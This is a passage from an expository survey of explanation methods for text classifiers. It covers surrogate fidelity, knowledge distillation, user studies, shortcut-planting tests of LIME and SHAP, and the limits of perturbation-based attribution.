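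A reader can look at all of a small tree or a short list of rules, but a linear model has a weight for every word in the vocabulary, so the reader usually sees only the largest weights. The fidelity figure is for the full model, with its thousands of weights, while the reader sees perhaps 40. Measuring fidelity again with all the other weights set to zero would show how well the visible weights imitate the classifier on their own.

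A surrogate's weights can also mislead because the surrogate learns from complete texts, in which some words tend to occur together. If reviews that mention "husband" often mention "anniversary" too, and the classifier responds only to "husband", the surrogate may still give "anniversary" some weight, especially if its training penalises large weights. Deleting "anniversary" from a review would nevertheless leave the classifier's output unchanged.

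### From TREPAN to distilled trees

The idea of training a simple model to imitate a classifier is two decades older than LIME. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a neural network and builds a decision tree that approximates the network's behaviour. In his doctoral thesis, Craven (1996) treated extracting a readable model as an ordinary learning problem, with the network's outputs as the labels.

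As a decision tree grows, each branch has fewer examples to learn from. After ten levels of even splits, 1,000 examples leave about one per branch. A program that can query the network can solve this problem by generating more inputs for a branch with few examples and having the network label them. TREPAN also uses more flexible tests than most trees, which Cesarini and colleagues describe as M-of-N splits. For a text, one such test might be whether at least two of the words "husband", "vacation" and "Chicago" occur. An ordinary tree would need several splits to check this.

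Researchers later used imitation to make large networks smaller. According to *Rectified Decision Trees* (2020), this work, known as knowledge distillation, began with Hinton and colleagues, who trained a small "student" network on the softened outputs of a large "teacher". Softening means dividing the raw scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

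$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raw scores of 2 for positive and −1 for negative give a probability of 0.95 for positive at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 3$. The student learns more from these probabilities than from labels alone, because two reviews with confidences of 0.99 and 0.55 have the same label even though the second is nearly borderline.

One later version used a "soft" decision tree as the student. An input to a soft tree takes every path with some probability, which makes the tree much harder to follow than a standard one. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018), Liu and colleagues instead trained standard trees on a network's raw scores. These trees were significantly more accurate than trees trained in the usual way, both on handwritten digits and on positions from the board game Connect-4. The researchers did not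 test text, and they wanted a more accurate tree rather than a description of the network. A tree can become more accurate by learning from a network without copying its mistakes, but someone who wants to understand the network most needs to know about those mistakes.

### Fidelity and its baseline

Fidelity is the share of new texts on which the surrogate gives the same output as the classifier, so it is the same measure as the simulation accuracy of Pruthi and colleagues' student networks. Some researchers use the word for other measures. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), fidelity is an error, so lower values are better. For classification it compares the two models' probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$ for each class $k$:

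$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{q_k}\big)^2$$

The two definitions can give conflicting results. If the classifier is 90% confident in "positive" and the surrogate is 60% confident, they predict the same label, but the error is 0.065. If their confidences are 51% and 49%, they predict different labels, but the error is only 0.0002.

High agreement on labels can be less impressive than it looks, because two models that are good at the same task will agree most of the time anyway. Take two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on a balanced task with two classes, and suppose their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

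$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

A surrogate with 82% fidelity may therefore have learned only the task, and nothing specific to the classifier. In the hotel review experiment, the same calculation gives 80% agreement between BERT (89.8% accurate) and the separate logistic regression (87.8%), although the logistic regression wasn't trained on BERT's outputs. Their actual agreement is probably higher, because models trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same texts.

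Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is at the level expected from the class shares alone and 1 when agreement is perfect. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes a kappa criterion among four that a surrogate must meet. Kappa corrects for agreement gained by always predicting the more common class, but not for agreement that arises because both models are often right. In the example above, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64, which looks respectable even though the surrogate captures nothing specific to the classifier.

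A more useful baseline is the same kind of simple model trained on the correct labels. If it agrees with the classifier almost as often as the surrogate does, imitation has added little. Agreement on the classifier's errors is even more informative. A classifier with 90% accuracy gets 100 of 1,000 texts wrong. An equally accurate surrogate with independent errors would reproduce about 10 of those mistakes, while a faithful one should reproduce nearly all of them. Hase and Bansal balanced their tests on people between correct and incorrect predictions for the same reason. On such a set, the surrogate with independent errors would agree with the classifier only 50% of the time.

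Cesarini and colleagues used the 1,000 most common words in their measurements on IMDb film reviews, which show how much a surrogate's fidelity depends on its form.

| Surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 |
| Naive Bayes (another simple word-counting model) | 0.90 |
| Decision tree with 20 rules | 0.78 |
| Two short rules | 0.62 |
| Random rules | 0.51 |

The logistic regression's fidelity of 0.99 is weak evidence about neural networks, because the classifier was a linear support vector machine that counts words. Logistic regression has the same form, so it could copy the classifier almost exactly. The tree did poorly, with a fidelity of 0.76 at 10,000 words. The classifier was right on 86.3% of the test reviews, so a person who judged whether each review was favourable could probably predict its output better than the tree did. The tree was not especially easy to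 read either, since its rules had more than eight conditions on average.

### What a bag of words leaves out

The usual surrogate for a text classifier receives a bag of words, a record of which words occur in the text and sometimes how often. If it is also linear, it cannot represent negation. Consider a classifier that labels "good" and "not bad" positive and "bad" and "not good" negative. A linear surrogate with a starting value $b$ and one weight per word would have to satisfy four conditions:

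$$b + w_{\text{good}} > 0, \qquad b + w_{\text{good}} + w_{\text{not}} < 0$$

$$b + w_{\text{bad}} < 0, \qquad b + w_{\text{bad}} + w_{\text{not}} > 0$$

The first line requires a negative weight for "not" and the second a positive one, so the surrogate gets at most three of the four texts right.

A decision tree can handle this case by checking for "not" and then for "bad". But "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so no model that receives only a bag of words can distinguish them, whereas BERT can give them different labels.

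Developers can add pairs of neighbouring words to the surrogate's inputs, so that "not bad" gets its own weight. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible ordered pairs, and even the pairs that occur in practice make the explanation much longer. Neighbouring pairs also can't capture how words affect each other at a distance. In "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", "not" comes three words after "masterpiece", so no pair contains both.

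These failures may barely affect fidelity. If negation decides the output in only 4% of reviews, a surrogate could mispredict the classifier's output on all of them and still have 96% fidelity. Yet a reader may care most about these reviews, because a classifier is more likely to make mistakes on unusual wording than on plain praise.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar data

Fidelity also depends on the texts used to measure it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified model that matches a transformer on familiar inputs also matches it on new kinds of input. They simplified part of the transformer itself and left the rest unchanged, rather than training a separate surrogate.

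Their first transformers learned to complete sequences of brackets such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed. The training sequences had up to ten brackets open at once. The researchers then simplified the numbers that determine which earlier positions the model attends to, either by keeping only the main directions in which they vary or by sorting them into clusters.

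With only four directions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. The original also handled new arrangements almost perfectly, but the simplified model often made different predictions there, so someone who relied on it would have expected failures that the original did not have.

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that made the model attend only to the position with the highest score. This version was faithful to the original on new arrangements, but it erred in the opposite direction on sequences with more open brackets than in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. A simplification's faithfulness on one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence of its faithfulness on another.

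The researchers repeated the test with larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer programs. They trained these models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models matched the originals less well on the new languages. The gap was largest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on these names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for an unfamiliar language. There was no clear gap on Java programs with deeper nesting, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

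Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the strongest patterns in the data used to make it and loses weaker ones that matter on other data. The same could easily happen to a surrogate of a text classifier. One trained on reviews of city hotels may learn that "Chicago" counts towards "fake" without learning how the classifier treats reviews of rural guesthouses. This is an analogy, because the experiments used small transformers and neither task was text classification. Developers can easily check for the problem by running the classifier and the surrogate on texts from other sources and comparing their outputs, since measuring fidelity requires no labels.

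### Replacing the classifier

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm, and that developers should build interpretable models instead. By the same reasoning, a surrogate that always matches the classifier makes the classifier unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about the classifier's output for one text in ten.

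Banks have an interest in using the simple model in place of the complex one. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) describes decision trees that learn from a more complex model and then work without it. The tree makes the decisions and serves as its own explanation.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-authored, restates her proposal as a rule that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use an opaque model until they have proved that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. For text, the accuracy lost by switching to an interpretable model depends on the task. The loss may be small for fake hotel reviews, since Arora and colleagues' logistic regression was only two points less accurate than BERT. It is probably larger for film reviews. BERT classified 93.5% of IMDb reviews correctly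 in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, compared with 86.3% for Cesarini and colleagues' linear classifier. If the test reviews were comparable, replacing BERT with the linear classifier would roughly double the number of errors.

The main reply to Rudin's objection is that a surrogate can be faithful enough to be informative and still be noticeably less accurate than the classifier. Another reply is that the people who need an explanation often cannot replace the model. For example, a journalist investigating a platform's fake review filter can train a surrogate on its decisions but cannot make the platform use the surrogate.

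The second half of the dilemma is also less serious than it sounds, because a program can run both models on a text and withhold the surrogate's explanation when their labels differ. But two models can assign the same label while relying on different features of the text. For a decision about bail or a loan, where the reasons matter to the person affected, Rudin's objection seems right to me if a readable model of similar accuracy exists.

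### Which explanations people prefer

Cesarini and colleagues also asked 42 people to compare explanations of the film review classifier from two surrogates (a logistic regression and a decision tree), LIME and Anchors. Participants rated their satisfaction with each explanation from 1 to 5 and chose the one they trusted most. There were 39 valid answers.

| Explanation | Scope | Format | Satisfaction | Most trusted by |
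|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Global | Words | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | Global | Rules | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | Local | Rules | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | Local | Words | 2.55 | 2 |

Cesarini and colleagues place Anchors between local and global because one rule can apply to a group of texts. Satisfaction depended more on scope than on format. The two global explanations averaged 3.00 and the other two 2.59, while words and rules averaged almost the same. Trust depended on both scope and format.

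The participants' comments suggest that these answers measure plausibility. People who chose the tree wrote that its words were "really related to the movie" or that it sounded like a review. A surrogate gives its largest weights to words that matter across thousands of reviews, such as common terms of praise, so these words look sensible, whereas LIME can only use words from the review it is explaining.

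Cesarini and colleagues found local explanations more practical, but they measured usefulness by how quickly people classified a review. Rules shortened response times, most clearly with Anchors, whereas lists of words generally lengthened them, with some improvement for LIME. Participants judged whether the review was positive or negative and did not predict the classifier's output. They could also answer quickly by following the explanation without reading the review. The survey's template presents the tree's rules as instructions to choose "positive" or "negative". The study therefore shows which explanations people like and which save them time, but not whether a global surrogate helps them understand a classifier.

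### Tutorials from simple models and from BERT

Lai, Liu and Tan's *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested whether models could teach people to recognise fake reviews, using the same 1,600 hotel reviews as Arora and colleagues. A linear support vector machine classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly and BERT 90.9%, a difference of about 15 reviews out of 320.

In a tutorial, participants guessed whether each of ten training reviews was genuine or fake, then saw the correct answer, the model's prediction and the ten most important words in colour. Some participants instead read guidelines from earlier research, for example that fake reviews tend to focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. Afterwards everyone judged 20 new reviews.

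The first of three experiments tested tutorials with 480 Mechanical Turk workers in six groups, who had no help during the final task. People who had taken a tutorial got about 60% right. They did better than the group without training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines tutorial and the one with ten randomly chosen examples. Random examples worked as well as those chosen by SP-LIME or by the researchers' own method, which repeats important words at intervals because spaced repetition helps students remember. Even so, 73.8% of those who took a tutorial found it useful.

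Interviews with 16 engineering students help to explain the small gains. All 12 who studied examples were confused about why the highlighted words counted as genuine or fake, and seven just memorised them. One student's summary was "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". The students could not learn from the highlights why "Chicago" suggests a fake review. All the hotels were in Chicago, and people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

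In the second experiment, workers also saw highlights on the new reviews. Highlights coloured by the class each word supported raised accuracy to about 70%, while single-colour highlights made no significant difference. Nguyen's workers had faced the same problem.

The third experiment compared the two models, again with 480 people. The highlights came from the linear model's coefficients, from LIME applied to BERT, or from BERT's attention weights. People were most accurate with the linear model's highlights, followed by LIME's and then attention's, and all the differences were significant (p < .001). Tutorials helped with every kind of highlight. People probably did worst with the attention highlights because these had only one colour, while those from LIME and the linear model had two.

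So people learned more from the less accurate model. As with Arora and colleagues' surrogate, the linear model's consistent weights may have helped. But Lai and colleagues kept the highlights on the screen during the test, while Arora and colleagues removed them beforehand. The linear model's colours may therefore also have helped by making its answer easier to guess, since participants could compare the amounts of red and green.

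However, the linear model learned from the correct labels rather than BERT's outputs, so it was not a surrogate. Lai and colleagues also scored people on recognising fake reviews, not on predicting either model. The result supports using a simple model to teach people about a *task*. To test whether simple models teach people about BERT, researchers would have to train the linear model on BERT's labels and score participants on how often they predict BERT's answers, including on reviews it gets wrong.

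### From many local explanations to a general rule

Researchers can also describe a classifier's general behaviour without training a surrogate, by summarising many local explanations. People do this informally when they look at a few highlighted texts, perhaps chosen by SP-LIME, and conclude that the classifier relies on words of praise. *ExplainReduce* automates part of this by reducing a large collection of local models to a small set, from which it picks one for each input.

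*ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) provides a way to check such conclusions. It expresses each conclusion as a rule with two parts: the words it covers and the range in which their attribution scores should fall. Three measures describe the rule's quality. Coverage is the share of all words in the data to which the rule applies. Validity is the share of covered words whose scores fall in the range. Sharpness is 1 minus the probability that a random word's score would fall in the range, so it is high when the range is narrow.

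The first example comes from a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa. In one sentence, SHAP gives "memorable" a score of 0.48. A reader might conclude that words at least as positive as "memorable" generally score between 0.48 and 1. This rule is correct for 3.1% of the words it covers.

| Rule | Coverage | Validity | Random scores in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive words score 0.48 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
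| Very positive words score −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Nine rules for all words | 100% | 89.4% | 73.8% |

Widening the range makes the rule valid but nearly uninformative, since it then means little more than that very positive words rarely count against a positive prediction. The last column serves the same purpose as the baseline for fidelity. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules that together cover every word. Their validity on new sentences is 89.4%, but random scores would fall in the same ranges about 74% of the time. They call this a crude understanding.

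They also simulated the informal approach by deriving rules from 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences. With 10 sentences, only one combination of rule and method was valid more than 80% of the time. Sentences chosen by SP-LIME's method generally led to less valid rules than randomly chosen sentences, because the method favours variety and so underrepresents common words. Participants in the tests of LIME and SHAP often saw 10 to 40 explained texts. Their failure to derive reliable rules is not surprising if a program cannot do so from that many.

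Checking a rule can also correct a reader's expectations. For common words such as "the" and "of", which should hardly matter to sentiment, 36% of SHAP scores fell outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05, and they tended to be positive. Zhou and colleagues traced this to SHAP's masked copies, where missing words make sentences ungrammatical, and the classifier treats ungrammatical sentences as more negative. This is true of the classifier but matters little for reviews written in normal English.

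The method has limitations. Each set of rules took about three hours to write, even with software that adjusts the ranges automatically. Summarising thousands of word scores also cannot show how words act together. A second set of rules, for LIME explanations of a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same, had similar validity (90.0%) and was only slightly sharper. Most importantly, the rules describe SHAP or LIME scores rather than the classifier's predictions, so a valid rule will still be wrong about the classifier if the scores are unfaithful.

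### Rules and answers in plain language

Recent methods replace single words with broader concepts or ordinary sentences. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts compact rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text. For each task, it uses 16 weighted variables, each recording whether a text contains a certain kind of evidence. Such a rule can avoid the "not bad" problem because a variable can stand for praise however the writer expresses it.

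The rules can also run without the original classifier, which brings them close to the replacement Rudin wants. However, they still need a way to decide whether the evidence is present. *J-Miner* uses a smaller neural network for this, with 33 million parameters compared with the classifier's 800 million, and a person can't read that network as they can the rules.

Part of the high fidelity may also come from the small network, which is itself unreadable. The rules matched the classifier more often when they used the network's readings of the evidence than when they used the values taken from the classifier itself. When the two sets of values led to different scores, the network's values moved the score towards the classifier's verdict 86% or 91% of the time, depending on how the researchers had trained the network. Its errors may therefore have leaked the verdict, much as explanations in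 a simulation test can leak the prediction.

*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) lets users ask questions instead of reading a fixed explanation. A language model translates each question into a database query over stored local explanations, then reports the result in words with supporting statistics and examples. The system explains image classifiers, but the same approach could answer a question about a text classifier, such as "How often does 'not' count towards a positive review?" The evaluation tests whether the system interprets questions correctly and copes with errors in their wording. Both abilities are necessary, but a correct query over unfaithful explanations still gives a misleading answer, and fluent wording may make that answer more convincing.

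*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) makes the explanation part of the classifier. The method learns a set of rules in ordinary English from labelled texts and puts them in a language model's prompt. The model then applies them to each new text and writes out its reasoning. The rules do not imitate a separate model, so fidelity in the usual sense does not arise. But a language model can classify many texts well without any rules, and may do so while appearing to follow those in its prompt. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of inherent interpretability also need verification, and a simple check here would be to reverse one rule and see whether the predictions that supposedly depend on it change.

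## Tests with planted shortcut words

People cannot learn how a classifier works from inaccurate scores, so the explanations, rather than the people who used them, may be to blame for the disappointing results of some experiments. Checking the scores is difficult because nobody has a list of the words BERT relies on, and attribution methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT sentiment classifier. In one sentence, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from one gradient method, a middling score from integrated gradients and the lowest score from LIME. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate certain names with praise, as Nguyen's network had with "clint", could not confirm or rule this out from these scores.

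Bastings and colleagues avoided the problem by planting words that determined the label in the training data. They made sure the classifier had learned to use those words, then checked whether each attribution method ranked them first.

### Planting a shortcut

The researchers used three sets of texts: single sentences from film reviews (about 20 tokens each), full IMDb reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They wanted their shortcuts to resemble real ones, which often involve several words. For example, earlier studies had found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" alone is little help in predicting the label, since it could appear in any sentence.

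They therefore planted three kinds of shortcut, made of special tokens that did not occur in the original texts:

- Single token: the token "#0" or "#1" determines the label.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" determines the label, but only if another special token also occurs in the text.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" occur, and whichever comes first determines the label.

To make each planted example, a program copied a random text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label to the one the shortcut required, so a positive review could have a negative label. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For shortcuts that needed two tokens, the researchers also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

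They trained BERT and an LSTM on each mixture and tested them on texts that all contained the shortcut. BERT got at least 99.7% right on every test set and the LSTM at least 99.8%. The same networks trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in these texts could have indicated the label. Training on the planted data lowered average accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 points, so the classifiers had also learned the real task.

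Bastings and colleagues repeated the test using only texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar. This restriction excludes cases where the classifier might not need the shortcut because the planted label matches the review. For example, deleting "#1" from a favourable review labelled positive might change nothing, and a low score for the token would then be fair.

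### Which methods found the planted words

The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks in the top k, where k is the number of tokens planted. A single planted token must therefore rank first to score 1. If two are planted and only one is in the top two, the method scores 0.5.

Gradient methods need an extra step to get one score per token, because a token's embedding has several hundred numbers, each with its own gradient. One option is to take the square root of the sum of the squared gradients (the L2 norm). Another is to average the gradients, but then large positive and negative gradients cancel out. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the corresponding embedding number and adds up the results.

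The table gives precision averaged over the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered copies per text, and integrated gradients used placeholder tokens as its blank text.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
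| Gradient (average) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

LIME almost always found a single planted word, even on BERT, so it should be useful for finding shortcuts like "Posting" in the newsgroup messages. When the shortcut depended on two tokens, LIME's precision on BERT fell to about 0.75, and to 0.59 for the token-in-context shortcut on Wikipedia comments. A developer who saw only one of the two tokens near the top of LIME's ranking would probably misunderstand what the classifier had learned.

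Ranking tokens by the length of the gradient, one of the simplest methods, was almost perfect on BERT but much worse on the LSTM. For two-token shortcuts in Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go through an average of 26 tokens in the LSTM's ranking to find both parts of the token-in-context shortcut, and 13 for the ordered pair. On BERT, two were enough. Gradient times input had perfect precision for single-token shortcuts on the LSTM but poor precision on BERT. An attribution method's results on one kind of network are therefore a poor guide to its results on another. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each token's numbers past a layer as well as through it.

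The gradient's length is always positive, so it shows which words are important but not which class they support. This is a serious drawback for human readers. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, highlights clearly helped people only when the colours showed the class. A developer can find out which class a word supports by deleting it and running the classifier again.

### Small settings with large effects

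A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. LIME usually did better on BERT when it replaced removed words with the unknown-word token instead of the mask token. For the token-in-context shortcut in short sentences about films, its precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning had exposed the classifier to the unknown-word token but not to the mask token. They did not test SHAP, but the SHAP library uses the mask token by default for BERT, so it could have the same problem.

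The number of altered copies mattered mostly for the harder shortcuts. On IMDb reviews, LIME found the single token 91% of the time with 100 copies. For the ordered pair, precision was 0.44 with 100 copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. In human-subject experiments that used a few hundred copies per review, LIME would therefore probably have found one dominant word but may have missed combinations.

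Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With all-zero embeddings, a common choice, it did exactly as badly on BERT as gradient times input, and taking 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made no difference. The zero baseline may have done badly because BERT rescales its embeddings to a standard size before the first layer, which would undo most of the shrinking toward zero. Using mask tokens as the baseline raised precision for single tokens in short sentences about films from 0.29 to 0.71.

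These results come from one training run per network, and the planted tokens were unusually easy to find because each shortcut was almost enough to determine the label and the tokens were new to the vocabulary. In the hotel reviews, "family", "husband" and similar words were already ordinary vocabulary, and each shifted BERT's confidence only a little. Finding "#1" therefore does not guarantee that a method will find words like these, although a method that misses "#1" will probably miss them too.

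### Other measures of faithfulness on BERT

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) also found that gradient methods were the most faithful. The researchers trained five copies each of BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM on three tasks: film reviews, tweets, and pairs of sentences for which the classifier had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring tokens in steps of 10%, up to 100%, and recorded how quickly performance fell.

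Atanasova and colleagues report that LIME, occlusion (masking one word at a time) and Shapley value sampling are considerably less faithful than the gradient methods, and slower. On BERT, plain gradients got similar overall scores whether the researchers averaged the numbers in each word's gradient or took the gradient's length, unlike in the tests with planted words. Gradient times input, however, was among the best methods when they took the length of the products and among the worst when they averaged them. To judge the quality of a method's scores, a reader therefore needs to know how the numbers were combined as well as which method was used.

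These overall scores are hard to interpret because they combine faithfulness with four other properties, such as agreement with the words human annotators marked. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, so a method can raise its overall score without describing the classifier any better. Atanasova and colleagues found that high faithfulness did not necessarily go with high agreement. On BERT, LIME had the highest overall score for sentence pairs (0.809 out of 1) but only 0.553 for tweets. Shapley sampling got 0.481 on film reviews, less than random scores did (0.517).

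Another of the five properties is how well the word scores indicate the classifier's confidence. LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion were best at this, presumably because they calculate their scores from changes in confidence. This may help explain why people could guess a network's prediction so well from LIME's highlights in the experiments by Nguyen and by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. Another possible reason is that those experiments used simpler networks. Seven of the nine methods that Atanasova and colleagues compared were most faithful on the convolutional network, and the researchers suspect that large networks like BERT are harder to explain.

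Even faithful scores describe only one trained copy of a network. Wu and Ong fine-tuned BERT twice on the same data from different random starting points and compared the two copies' scores. For plain gradients, the correlation was 0.91 on short film reviews and 0.81 on full IMDb reviews. The scores may differ partly because the copies rely on somewhat different words, which can happen even when their accuracy is similar. Explanations of one version may therefore not apply after the developer retrains the network.

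### Texts the classifier never saw

LIME and SHAP run a classifier on texts with missing words. People rarely write such texts, so the classifier's outputs on them may reveal little about its behaviour on normal ones. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much BERT's accuracy fell on texts with missing words. The table shows the fall in percentage points.

| Task | One word deleted | Copies made by LIME |
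|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film sentences | 3.5 | 16.4 |
| Relation between two sentences | 4.9 | 25.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 1.1 | 17.9 |

Deleting a single word had little effect, but LIME's copies, which lose half their words on average, often changed the classifier's answer. Broken grammar doesn't explain all of these changes. A person would also misjudge many reviews with half the words missing, because the missing words may include the ones that expressed the verdict. LIME therefore tests the classifier in conditions unlike ordinary use, but these results don't measure how much this distorts LIME's scores.

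The same problem affects the usual tests of faithfulness, which also delete words. Pham and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a word. The first deletes the word and records the change in confidence. The second, input marginalisation, replaces it with words that BERT predicts for that position and averages the results. When the test deleted the top words, the deletion method scored better, with 0.424 against 0.473 (lower is better). When the test replaced the top words with BERT's predictions, input marginalisation scored better, with 0.492 against 0.507. Each test favoured the method that resembled it, much as Pruthi and colleagues suspected that deletion tests favour LIME.

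One remedy is to delete the top words from the training texts as well and train a new classifier on them, so that its training data contains the same kind of gaps as the test texts. Pham and colleagues did this with sentences about films. BERT was 92.6% accurate on the original sentences, and a classifier retrained after a random tenth of the words was deleted reached 89.2%. When they instead deleted the tenth that scored highest, the retrained classifier's accuracy fell to 74.6% using the deletion method's scores and 76.2% using the replacement method's, so both methods had found informative words.

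However, tests that retrain the classifier can make a faithful explanation look poor. Suppose "husband" and "anniversary" both suggest a fake review, and the original classifier relies only on "husband". A faithful explanation would highlight "husband", but a new classifier trained without that word could switch to "anniversary" and do nearly as well. Planted words avoid this problem because the researchers know what the original classifier uses.

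### Filling the gaps with BERT

Input marginalisation, which replaces words instead of deleting them, can also give misleading scores. BERT can guess a missing "stepping" in "stepping stone" with a probability of 0.98, so the method mostly replaces the word with itself. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the word gets a score near zero however much the classifier depends on it. Pham and colleagues found that the scores for the words of "hot air balloons" also stayed near zero, even after they had randomised the classifier's last layer three times. The problem is common, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the task.

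Pham and colleagues then had BERT fill the gaps in LIME's altered copies with its most likely word each time. On film sentences, this slightly lowered LIME's agreement with the words that human annotators had marked, from an F1 score of 0.568 to 0.557 (1 is perfect). Training BERT further on film reviews first did not help. In the retraining tests, however, LIME with BERT's replacements was slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME.

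The two results are compatible, because agreement with annotators measures plausibility and retraining measures how informative the words are. Neither directly measures whether the repaired LIME describes the classifier better. The repair may also introduce an error, because when BERT restores a deleted word, LIME's regression still records the word as absent even though the classifier has read it.

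### Fluent rewrites

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps. For each altered copy, the program selects the words to keep, and the language model must leave those exactly as they are and replace the others. Its instructions are to preserve the classifier's label in half of the copies and to change it in the other half, where it may replace "terrible" with "great" but not with a synonym such as "poor". LIME's regression then runs on 20 copies per text instead of the usual 5,000.

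The researchers tested the method on BERT with 150 texts: 50 film sentences, 50 posts containing hate speech or offensive language, and 50 ungrammatical sentences. People had marked the words in each text that justified its label. The scores below (ROC-AUC) give the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so ranking words at random would score about 0.5.

| Method | Film sentences | Hate speech and offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
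|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME with free paraphrases | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three tasks, and Mihaila and colleagues present this as evidence that its explanations are more faithful. But the scores measure plausibility, because they compare the explanations with what people marked rather than with what BERT used. The researchers also left out every text that BERT misclassified, where a shortcut would be most likely to show.

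The language model may have raised the agreement by itself. It has learned which words usually express sentiment, and the program was designed to replace such words. If BERT relied on something odd, like a director's name, an explanation built this way might still point to "terrible". The results also changed with the language model. Switching to GPT-4.1 lowered the score on film sentences from 0.681 to 0.578, although the classifier was the same.

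LIME's score of 0.255 also needs an explanation. Mihaila and colleagues write that copies with missing words provide no signal about grammar, because the classifier finds all of them ungrammatical. That should produce a score of about 0.5. Instead, LIME consistently ranked the marked words below the others, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. There was some systematic cause, perhaps how the researchers handled positive and negative weights, so the large improvement over LIME on this task is not very informative.

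Planting shortcuts would be a much better test of fluent rewrites. LIME-LLM couldn't use a language model's general knowledge to guess that "#1" decides whether a review is positive, so it could find the token only from the classifier's behavior.

### What SHAP scores cannot settle

Improving the altered copies would not remove every difficulty. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP scores and integrated gradients are unreliable for answering some questions about a model's behaviour, even when calculated exactly.

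The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME's scores are generally not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

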